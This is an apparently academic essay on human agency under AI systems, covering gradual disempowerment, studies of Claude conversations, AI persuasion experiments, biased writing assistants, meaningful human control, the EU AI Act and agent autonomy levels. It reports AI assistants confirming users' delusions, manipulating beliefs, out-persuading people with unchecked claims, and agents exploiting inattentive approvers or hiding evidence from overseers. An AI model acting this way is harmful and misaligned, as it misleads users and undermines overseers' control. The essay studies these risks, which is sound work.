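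States rely on people for taxes, administration and force. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay carrying out orders. A state that drew its revenue from AI companies and used AI systems as its clerks and police would have less reason to listen to its citizens. It would be like Pettit's ruler, whose oil lets him be generous to his subjects without depending on them.

Losses in one area could make losses in the others more likely. Owners with more money could influence politics, governments could change the rules that protect workers, and cultural change could lead people to see all this as normal. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would make this process hard to stop, because a firm or a country that kept people in roles where they were slower and more expensive than AI would fall behind. People might eventually be unable to regain their influence, even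 though no one had decided to take it from them.

Sensible decisions could lead to this at the clinic. Suppose every clinic in a region hands its referrals to software because the software is cheaper and makes fewer errors. Each manager can still switch it off, so by her own records she has as much power as before. After ten years, no clinic employs anyone who can assess a bad back, and surgeons accept referrals only in the software's format. A manager could still switch the software off, but then nobody would be referred.

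One objection is that people would still own the AI systems and have votes. If the systems did what their owners and citizens asked, people could tell them to guard human interests and warn of any drift away from those interests. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that property and votes are only as strong as the institutions that enforce them, and those institutions would no longer need people. This reply seems right about the long term but weaker about the early years, when people would still hold most of the important positions and could use AI systems to organise, investigate and check what governments told them.

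Another objection is that institutions already look after people whose work they don't need. Retired people in many countries have pensions and political influence, and children have legal protection. So being needed can't be the only thing that makes institutions serve people. But retired people and children live among working adults who care about them and expect to be old themselves, so their position is poor evidence of what would happen if the economy needed hardly anyone's work.

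The argument also includes no estimate of how fast any of this would happen, and many of the steps could be partly reversed. Its main strength is that it identifies things to watch, such as whether people's wages, votes and refusals still affect outcomes. Later modelling has mostly been an attempt to make the concern measurable. Heitzig and Potham's measure of group power would fall if many people each lost a little power, but calculating it would first require a realistic model of the society in question.

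Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a measure that an organisation could calculate from its own records by comparing how often people got what they were pursuing with how often they would have got it by chance. These two rates give a minimum for how much information outcomes contain about people's goals. They intend the measure for monitoring only, because a system rewarded for good readings would learn to produce them. Their paper is a preprint and doesn't try the method on records from a real system. The AI model Claude drafted its text and derivations under one author's direction.

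The clinic could easily misuse such a monitor, because the method assumes that the manager is equally likely to want each result. In practice, she might approve nine referrals in ten. In version B, where every letter goes out, the records would then show that she got the result she wanted 90 percent of the time. Against an assumed chance rate of 50 percent, the formula would give her a score of at least 0.53 bits, although her true power over the letters is 0. To catch this error, the clinic would have to look separately at the letters she tried to stop. In version C, even that check would reveal no problem, because none of those letters would have been sent.

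## How AI systems can shape or replace a person's choice

In version C the manager's buttons work, so any measure of her power over the letters will miss what the system does to her. Finding that kind of damage requires looking at how people arrive at their views and decisions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *Who's in Charge?* by analysing 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, in one week of December 2025.

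### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might persuade her that the forest is only degraded scrubland. She might know that it isn't, but come to accept under pressure that economic needs should come first. Or she might understand the forest's condition and care about it, but be short of time and submit a comment the assistant drafted that doesn't express her position.

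The paper defines values as principles that guide a person across many situations. A transcript rarely reveals these, so the paper mostly rates the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could distort someone's beliefs, judgements or actions. It compares this to seeing a doctor. The doctor controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about their own health, so every consultation has some potential for disempowerment, but a good doctor doesn't disempower them.

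A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. Letting a minor factual error pass would count as mild, and confirming a delusion would count as severe. Over 95 percent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

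Anthropic published these approximate rates in a post about the study:

| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. Rates vary widely by topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with about 5 percent for health and for society and culture, and less than 1 percent for software development, the most common topic. Anthropic's post gives somewhat higher figures for the first three topics, so all of these figures are best treated as rough.

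In the worst cases of belief distortion, the assistant usually agreed with something the user already suspected, and less often made up a claim itself. It told people that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, using words like "CONFIRMED". When users asked about right and wrong, it called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told them to leave. It also wrote whole sequences of romantic messages, including emojis and the times to send them, and users appeared to send these with few or no changes.

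### Approval, regret and a rise without a known cause

Sharma and colleagues analysed over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had given Claude's responses a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

Users gave below-average ratings when they seemed to have acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own. Some had sent a message the assistant wrote, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". But users who had taken on false beliefs gave above-average ratings, presumably because they still held those beliefs. A company that relied on user ratings would therefore miss the false beliefs.

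In the December sample, the researchers found signs of actual belief distortion in 0.048 percent of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018 percent. They found no signs of actual distortion in value judgements. These rates are probably underestimates, because harm counted only if the user revealed it in the same conversation.

The ratings matter because developers have long trained assistants on human approval, often through a preference model, a program that learns to predict which responses people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change how often answers were disempowering. This is less alarming than the raw thumbs data, but it also means the training signal did little to protect users on those prompts.

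The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics can't fully explain the increase. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the increase was gradual. Users may have become more willing to confide in the assistant, or the people who leave ratings may have changed. Complaints about simple mistakes may also have become rarer as assistants improved, leaving personal conversations overrepresented in the sample. The researchers couldn't tell which of these was responsible.

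Anthropic employed two of the four researchers, and its models rated the conversations, so the company was in effect studying its own product. The researchers published their rating instructions, so others can repeat the analysis on a different assistant if they can get the conversations. Outsiders mostly can't get them, though Anthropic has piloted a programme in which three external institutions designed their own studies of Claude data.

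### Empowered with few options

Sharma and colleagues' definition of situational disempowerment is a version of the response-choice account. They say a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts from his own values. Similarly, someone who values deep friendships may read people well and put in the effort, but still have few friends because everyone has moved away. She isn't situationally disempowered, because the definition doesn't require the world to conform to her values.

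They also say that situational disempowerment "concerns outcomes, not capacities", where "outcomes" means what happens to the user's beliefs, judgements and actions, not what happens in the world. The woman who submits the wrong comment about the forest could have written the right one, so she has kept her capacity, but her action didn't fit her values. Whether anyone cuts down the forest doesn't affect the assessment.

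Epictetus would have objected to the requirement of accurate beliefs, because he held people responsible for assenting too quickly. Under this definition, a false belief disempowers someone however carefully she formed it, which makes the definition quite broad. Version C rightly counts as disempowering, since the manager ends up with a false picture of the patient. Version B also counts if she wrongly believes that her "reject" button works. Once she learns that it doesn't, that reason no longer applies, although the letters still go out. But the researchers include actions that others take on a person's behalf, so a letter sent in her name against her decision might still qualify.

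### AI systems against expert persuaders

Experiments can establish that an assistant changed people's minds, but transcripts can't, because nobody knows what the user would otherwise have thought. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants to be persuaded.

In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, had a text conversation with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

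The human persuaders included ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm took part in a later experiment.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
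|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them. The debaters could also see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved slightly, but the improvement could have been due to chance, and the AI system still led by 4.1 points.

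The AI system lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, it also made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for only 75 percent. This comparison doesn't prove that making more claims caused the persuasion, but it is consistent with the effect of the limits. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Whether they felt a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

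In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI system by 21.3 pence.

Most of the influence wore off. The researchers surveyed 2,782 participants from the policy experiments again five to ten months later. The AI system's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared. One conversation with an unfamiliar persuader in a paid survey seems to have little lasting effect on people's political views. But many people talk to an assistant every day, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

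### Assistants that finish the sentence

The participants in those experiments at least knew that someone was arguing with them, whereas people who use a writing assistant may think it is only helping with the wording.

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that favoured social media, some had one that opposed it, and others wrote alone. People with a biased assistant were twice as likely as those who wrote alone to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

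*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, followed this up in 2026 with two experiments on 2,582 people. Participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote while the assistant offered biased completions. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, by around half a point on a five-point scale according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. They did not notice the change. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that explaining the bias to participants, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

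*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that when an opinionated assistant offers text as a writer types, she shifts from searching her memory for ideas to evaluating the assistant's ideas and building on them. In Stoic terms, the assistant supplies the impressions, and she still gives or withholds assent. She may therefore keep the sense of having decided, which Kong calls decision-level agency, because she did accept or reject each suggestion. But she has partly lost the chance to come up with a different idea.

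People don't always check carefully whether AI-written text says what they think. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,501 British adults gave their opinions on political proposals and an AI system turned these into paragraphs. The researchers asked the participants to edit each paragraph until it reflected what they thought. The participants changed only 23 percent of the paragraphs, mostly in small ways. This may mean that the other paragraphs were accurate, or that participants accepted text that only roughly matched their views, in which case someone could submit a comment that misstates their opinion.

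### Giving reasons and getting around them

According to Sharma and colleagues, the philosopher Carina Prunkl's 2024 paper on AI and human autonomy distinguishes authenticity, which is pursuing goals that are truly one's own, from agency, the capacity to pursue goals and influence the world. A biased writing assistant threatens authenticity, while a "reject" button that doesn't work threatens agency. But outside influences shape everyone's goals, so we still need to know which ones make a goal less one's own.

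Accounts of manipulation try to answer this. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Biased completions seem to fit this definition. Mor Naaman, a researcher at Cornell University, calls their effect "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. But the views of participants who were warned about the bias beforehand shifted just as much, which poses a problem for this account because the bias didn't need to be hidden to work. A defender of the account could reply that these participants knew the assistant was biased but didn't notice it changing their views.

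On Robert Noggle's account, a manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something in a way that falls short of the standards the manipulator himself accepts for beliefs, desires and emotions. This doesn't require secrecy, so a guilt trip can be manipulative even when the victim sees what is going on. But it does require someone who is trying to manipulate. In version C, the supplier may have deliberately put the worst pain scores at the top of the screen to win approvals, or the software may have learned from past clicks that this order gets more approvals, without anyone intending it. The supplier's intentions matter for deciding whom to blame, but the manager's judgement suffers equally in both cases.

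The rough test in the clinic case was to reverse the recommendation for the same patient. A more useful version here is to ask whether the influence depends on how good the reasons are. Influence respects a person's judgement to the extent that it would fail if the reasons were bad. An honest colleague who had to argue for the wrong referral would struggle to persuade the manager, because the record wouldn't support her and the manager could check it. In Jakesch's experiment, the merits of social media were the same for everybody, yet people's opinions moved in whichever direction he had set the assistant to favour.

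Hackenburg and colleagues' results look worse under this test than one might expect. Their AI systems gave arguments, which people considered, rather than flashing images or playing on hidden fears. But accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion, so listeners weren't filtering out the inaccurate ones. A conversation can consist entirely of apparent reasons and still bypass someone's judgement if the reasons come faster than she can check them.

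### Books, friends and experts

A sceptic might say that people have always got their opinions from books, friends and experts, and nobody calls this a loss of agency. Most voters can't check a human campaigner's claims either. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, humans who made more claims were also more persuasive, and the AI system was no more persuasive than the humans when it worked at human speed.

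Much of this is right, since nobody would have agency if influence were enough to damage it. Hackenburg and colleagues add that much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so AI persuasion should be compared with whatever it replaces. Some of the models they tested made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A person who swapped a partisan leaflet for one of the more accurate models might judge more independently.

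But people usually have ways to judge claims made in books or by friends. A book is the same for every reader, so reviewers can find its errors, and a reader can put it down for a week and read a competing one. People learn over the years which friends exaggerate. A private conversation with an AI system leaves little for anyone else to check, and the system produces new claims for as long as the user keeps typing.

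A person's friends have different biases, which partly cancel out. If millions of people use one assistant, its bias pushes them all the same way. The company that builds it could also decide which positions it will argue for, a power similar to that of the owner of a country's only newspaper. We can hold an assistant to the same standard as a newspaper or a friend, but it may fail more often.

### Removing the option

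A system can also take away a person's choice without affecting their judgement. Lucy, in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, compares two ways to stop speeding. A legislature can set a speed limit, publicise it and punish drivers who break it. Each driver then has to know the limit and decide whether to obey. Or engineers can build cars that won't exceed the limit, so the driver doesn't have to know it or decide anything. Lucy follows the legal scholar Roger Brownsword in calling the second approach technological management. Fences and safes are old examples, but networked devices could extend it to most of daily life.

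Lucy uses "agency" to mean being aware of the world, deliberating about it, and being able to control how one acts in it. He separates this from autonomy, which involves evaluating one's own desires. A person who follows every impulse can therefore be an effective agent without being autonomous. Someone can also be autonomous while doing almost nothing, for example if she has chosen a life of pure contemplation and others feed her.

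Lucy then imagines replacing much of private law with technology. Contracts execute automatically, electronic boundaries keep people off land that isn't theirs, and a digital register records who owns what. Infallible self-driving cars and AI surgeons make negligence impossible. He argues that this would reduce human agency if the rest of society stayed the same. Nobody would decide whether to keep a contract or take care on the road, and nobody could dispute the register unless its designers had allowed for it.

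He considers three objections:

- People might use their agency elsewhere once machines had freed them from dull decisions. Lucy accepts that this is possible but thinks it unlikely, because technology companies have so far shown little respect for their users' agency or privacy.
- The automated systems might gain whatever agency people lost, leaving the total unchanged. Lucy allows that such systems can be agents in his undemanding sense. He replies that people matter for their own sake and tools don't, so the transfer would still be a loss.
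- Agency may not be something anyone can count. Lucy borrows a method that Hillel Steiner and Ian Carter developed for freedom, which compares the kinds of action open to a person with those that other people have closed off.

In his example of counting, one person can walk down a street, take a neighbour's orange juice and walk away. A second person can do only two of these three things because an electronic boundary stops her from taking the juice, so she has less agency.

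The thought experiment's weak point is its assumption that everything else stays the same. If cars can't speed, fewer pedestrians die, and those who would have died can still act. Lucy counts the saved lives as a benefit of technological management, but not as agency. A complete count of available actions might well favour the cars that can't speed. Lucy acknowledges that his count also leaves out refraining. Keeping to a speed limit is mostly a matter of refraining from going faster, so his method can't measure what a law-abiding driver loses when cars can't speed.

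A better argument for Lucy's worry is that rules need exceptions. A driver with a badly bleeding passenger can break the speed limit and explain herself to a court afterwards, unless her car prevents her from speeding. Suppose the clinic has a rule against referring anyone to a surgeon without a scan, and a patient arrives who is losing feeling in both legs. The manager can break a rule in a handbook and answer for it, but if the software greys out the "approve" button, she has to find a way around it while the patient waits.

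On the outcome-control account, the grey button somewhat reduces her agency. Epictetus would say that it leaves her agency untouched, just as a locked door leaves a prisoner's untouched. The grey button is at least less deceptive than the one in version B, since she can see that it doesn't work and complain. But a system that never needs her judgement also gives her no practice in using it, so over the years she might lose agency on the response-choice account too.

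### Handing the decision over

People often voluntarily let an AI system make their choices. Anthropic writes that the users in the Claude conversations "are not being passively manipulated" but ask the assistant what to do, and it tells them.

Sharma and colleagues think deference is disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, judgements that aren't the person's own, or actions that don't fit her values. Children defer to their parents, and some adults choose to put themselves under another person's authority, without necessarily being disempowered. Losing a skill need not be disempowering either, as when someone can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS.

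That is a sensible standard, but often she can apply it only afterwards. Beforehand, it helps to have evidence that the system is reliable. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw an AI system's answer. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer 32.72 percent of the time. They knew only that the system had been trained for the task, and it was in fact biased. By contrast, Dietvorst and colleagues told people how far off a forecasting model was on average, so those who relied on it had a good reason to.

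Even an excellent record of accuracy doesn't help with every question. A navigation system can find the way to a town without knowing why someone wants to go there, but whether a woman should leave her husband depends partly on what she wants from a marriage. An assistant can still help her by asking what she values or laying out several ways of seeing the situation, which Sharma and colleagues rate as no distortion. This dependence on what a person wants probably explains much of the gap between conversations about relationships and conversations about software.

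It also matters whether a person can take back a decision she has delegated to an AI system. A manager who lets the system handle routine referrals and reads a sample every Friday keeps virtual control (the ability to step in when needed) only as long as she can still spot a mistake. If managers everywhere lost that skill, the loss would contribute to gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence over society.

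An assistant can still give an opinion. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that users' high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer, and an assistant that always turned the question back on the user would override her choice to defer. If the manager decides that the system may send routine letters without her, she is using her own judgement about how to spend her time. She makes no such judgement if she gradually spends less time reading the records without ever deciding to let the system act alone.

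## What human oversight has to secure

Many laws and company policies call for human oversight, meaning arrangements that let people watch, approve, correct or stop an AI system. A clinic can truthfully report that a human approves every referral even if its manager has gradually stopped reading the records. What oversight has to provide depends on which account of agency is right.

### Two lists of requirements

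On the outcome-control account, oversight has to make a person's decision change what happens. She needs to be able to:

- stop an action before it takes effect;
- reverse an action that has already taken effect, or at least limit the harm;
- change the goals the system pursues, and not only accept or reject what it proposes;
- do these things early enough for them to matter.

Pettit would add that nobody else should be able to take these powers away at will.

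On the response-choice account, oversight has to leave the decision her own. For that, she needs:

- accurate information that nobody has selected to win her approval;
- reasons she can assess, for example by checking them against the patient's record;
- time to think;
- freedom to refuse without penalty.

Epictetus would have left out the last item, because he thought a person who gives in to a threat still makes her own choice. But if the clinic counts rejections against the manager in her annual review, and she approves a referral to avoid a worse review, she is no longer deciding whether the patient needs a surgeon.

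Time is on both lists for different reasons. Holding every letter for a day before it is sent gives the manager time to stop it, but if she has 200 letters to get through that day, she still doesn't have time to think about each one.

| Version | Power over what happens | A decision of her own |
|---|---|---|
| A | She can stop the letter, but perhaps not recall it or change what the system proposes | Yes, if she has enough time and can refuse without penalty |
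| B | She can't stop the letter | Her view of the patient is her own, but she may wrongly believe that her button works |
| C | The same as in A | No, because the system hides evidence she needs |
| D | She can't stop the letter | No, for the same reason as in C |
| E | The letters match what she would decide, but she can't stop today's | She makes no decision about the patient |

Version A passed both of the rough tests that separated the two accounts, but it may not meet every requirement on either list. If the system only proposes surgeons, the manager can block a referral but can't send the patient to a physiotherapist instead. In version E, where the system acts on correct predictions of her decisions, she might reasonably let it handle routine letters, but she would need to choose which letters count as routine and see the others before the system sends them.

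### Meaningful human control

The best-known attempt to say what people need from oversight came out of the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave the idea a philosophical basis in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, arguing that being "in the loop" does not by itself give a person control of a system. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in the process but may have neither the information nor the options to influence it.

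Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from guidance control, which a person has when they act from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza applied this idea to the process inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply it to a whole arrangement of people, software and equipment, and they set two conditions.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would have behaved differently if the reasons or the facts had been different. This test comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. One program that fails the test learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well, but only because most of the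 wolves stood in snow. It was tracking the snow, and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that relied on a similar coincidence to choose its targets would not be under meaningful human control, however good its record.

The tracing condition replaces Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism be the person's own. Under this condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may fairly hold her to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases like the drunk driver, who can't control the car when it crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink.

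With automated systems, this earlier responsibility may lie with someone else. A pilot should check before take-off that the cockpit systems will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. But he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, who may be responsible for a crash if they did their work badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers have a duty to make such checks possible.

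Fischer and Ravizza left open whether the manager's screen is part of the mechanism behind her decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count interfaces as part of the system, so version C fails the tracking condition.

The account also partly solves the problem of the hidden backup, which would send the letter even if the manager rejected it. An inspector who treats the backup as part of the system will find that the letters don't depend on her reasons.

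Versions B and E are harder cases for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to human reasons, but they need not be the operator's. In version B, suppose the clinic's board has decided that every patient the system picks out should see a surgeon, and one board member understands the system well and accepts responsibility for it. The clinic might then have meaningful human control over its referrals, even though the manager's button does nothing. In version E, the system responds to the manager's reasons almost perfectly. If she understands how it works and accepts responsibility for the letters, it seems to satisfy both conditions even though she hasn't judged any of the patients herself. Meaningful human control therefore guarantees only that some human is in charge, and both lists require more than that for the manager.

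Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee that the human has good aims. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it and is therefore to blame.

### Which reasons, and whose

Later work has mostly tried to make the tracking condition more precise. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, asks what kind of reasons a system should track. According to Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, his answer is that it should track what really counts for or against an action, not whatever motivates the person in charge. But if some reasons hold for everyone, a system's response to them doesn't show who controls it. Baum and colleagues reply that many of the relevant reasons come from a person's role. For example, a clinic manager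 has to protect her patients' records because she runs the clinic.

They also use Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's 2020 distinction between reasons close to an action and reasons further from it. A self-driving car may respond very well to reasons to brake or change lanes without responding to the passenger's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly.

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) describes cases where the reasons don't settle what to do. Surgery might end a patient's pain sooner, while physiotherapy carries less risk, and neither consideration may outweigh the other. A system that responded to all the manager's reasons would still have to propose one treatment, and her reasons wouldn't explain why it proposed that one. Kozlovski argues that such cases make both tracking and tracing difficult. These decisions seem like good ones for a system to hand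 back to a person, ideally the patient.

Critics also complain that meaningful human control is too vague to apply. Liu and Xu report that it has no universally accepted definition and that the United States has objected to its subjectivity. Some researchers are trying to measure it. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines records of how people drive partly automated cars with questionnaires about how much control they felt they had. Using both is sensible because the two can differ.

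### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what the overseer herself needs. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that she is effective if and only if she has:

- causal power, which is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation, including what she could do and what would follow;
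- self-control, which is the ability to decide on any of the actions open to her and carry it out;
- fitting intentions, which means that she wants to reduce the risks, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

Causal power belongs to the outcome-control account. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace where everyone ignores what the overseer does. This exclusion rules out version B.

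Self-control belongs to the response-choice account, and Sterz and colleagues define it with reference to guidance control. An overseer can lose self-control through lack of sleep, or because watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is too dull for anyone to keep paying attention.

An overseer needs epistemic access on both accounts. The manager can't form her own view of a patient without the physiotherapist's note, and she can't use a stop button well unless she knows when to press it. Sterz and colleagues mention protecting her judgement by showing her the system's proposal only after she has made up her own mind.

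Neither account of agency requires fitting intentions. A racist who overrides a university's admissions system to keep out applicants of colour knows what he is doing and gets the result he wants, so he is fully an agent, though a bad overseer. A system that slowly taught the manager to care about the right things would improve her intentions, even if she never had a chance to question what it taught her. That could be enough for a clinic that only wants safe referrals, but it would not be enough for agency on the response-choice account.

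None of the four conditions clearly requires freedom from penalties. Sterz and colleagues say an option can be real but unattractive, so a manager who would lose her bonus by pressing "reject" still has causal power. They do notice a milder form of the problem. Overseers who have to file a report whenever they override a system may let a bad output stand because they doubt they could justify the override.

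A clinic can influence some of these conditions more easily than others. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies all four to the design of interfaces and jobs. It concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions, though satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. This requirement does not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026), an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

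The article's first paragraph requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The second gives the purpose as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and does not mention agency as a goal in its own right. The third requires measures that fit the system's risks, how autonomously it operates, and the context. The fourth lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues match the five clauses of this list to their own conditions, so the clauses can be sorted under the two accounts.

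| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Condition in Sterz and colleagues | Account it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Epistemic access | Both |
| 14(4)(b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system | Epistemic access and self-control | Response choice |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access | Response choice |
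| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power and self-control | Outcome control |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Causal power and self-control | Outcome control |

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, a fifth paragraph generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

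Version B clearly conflicts with clause (d), because the manager can't override anything. It is harder to show that Version C breaks the rules. Her buttons satisfy (d) and (e), and she may interpret the proposal correctly and know that people tend to trust computers, but she doesn't see the whole record. Sterz and colleagues point out that the fourth paragraph never mentions the system's input, although understanding the input can matter as much as understanding the output. A court could still read (a) as covering a system that hides evidence, but the supplier would have grounds to dispute that.

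The two lists also contain items that Article 14 leaves out or covers only indirectly. The article lets an overseer reject an output but not set the system's goals. It doesn't specify how much time she must have or protect her from penalties for rejecting outputs. Article 26 helps a little by requiring the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A manager whose employer punishes rejections arguably lacks both authority and support.

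### How much an agent leaves to its user

Article 14 doesn't specify at what point in a system's work a person should step in, which depends partly on how the two divide the work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent's autonomy as how far its developers designed it to operate without its user's involvement, and distinguishes five levels by the user's role.

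| Level | User's role | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Make the plans and decisions, with the agent's help on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edit the plan, share out the tasks and take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Give feedback, request changes and pause the agent, but perhaps not take over |
| 4 | Approver | Approve consequential actions and remove obstacles, for example by supplying a password |
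| 5 | Observer | Read the activity log and shut the agent down |

Feng and colleagues stress that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and that even a very capable agent can work at a low level. They propose that independent bodies issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The clinic could learn from such a certificate how often the agent involves a person, but not whether it gives that person an honest account.

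### Approving each action

"Approval" can describe two very different jobs. The clinic's manager approves every letter, which seems to give her as much control as possible. In Feng and colleagues' terms, an agent that must ask before every action has little autonomy. At level 4, the agent asks only about some actions and often has to work out for itself which ones are consequential.

Requiring a person's approval for each action lets her stop any of them, provided the controls work. It doesn't let her change what the system proposes, and it may not reveal patterns across actions. Baum and colleagues describe the head of a research group whose AI agent manages her correspondence. The agent turns down meetings when she is busy, and each refusal is reasonable. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the people it turns away are students she has a duty to supervise. She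 could have approved every refusal and still regretted the overall result.

On the response-choice account, approval is valuable only if the user thinks about each case. An agent that handles dozens of messages an hour leaves her little time to do that, and giving her the time would remove most of the benefit of using one. Feng and colleagues worry that bored users will approve whatever appears, and that an agent whose aims conflict with theirs could exploit this to get risky actions approved. An arrangement that demands constant attention is clearly fragile, though how well people oversee AI systems in practice is a separate question.

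### Watching and interrupting

Instead of approving letters, the manager could let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. This gives her virtual control, because her wishes affect the letters only when she intervenes. At level 5, she can only shut the agent down, which may be a poor option if it is handling 50 patients properly and one badly.

The power to interrupt also comes too late to prevent some harms. Stopping the system doesn't recall letters it has already sent, and the pattern of refused students appears only after a week of refusals. To have as much control over outcomes as an approver, an observer needs serious actions to be delayed and reversible.

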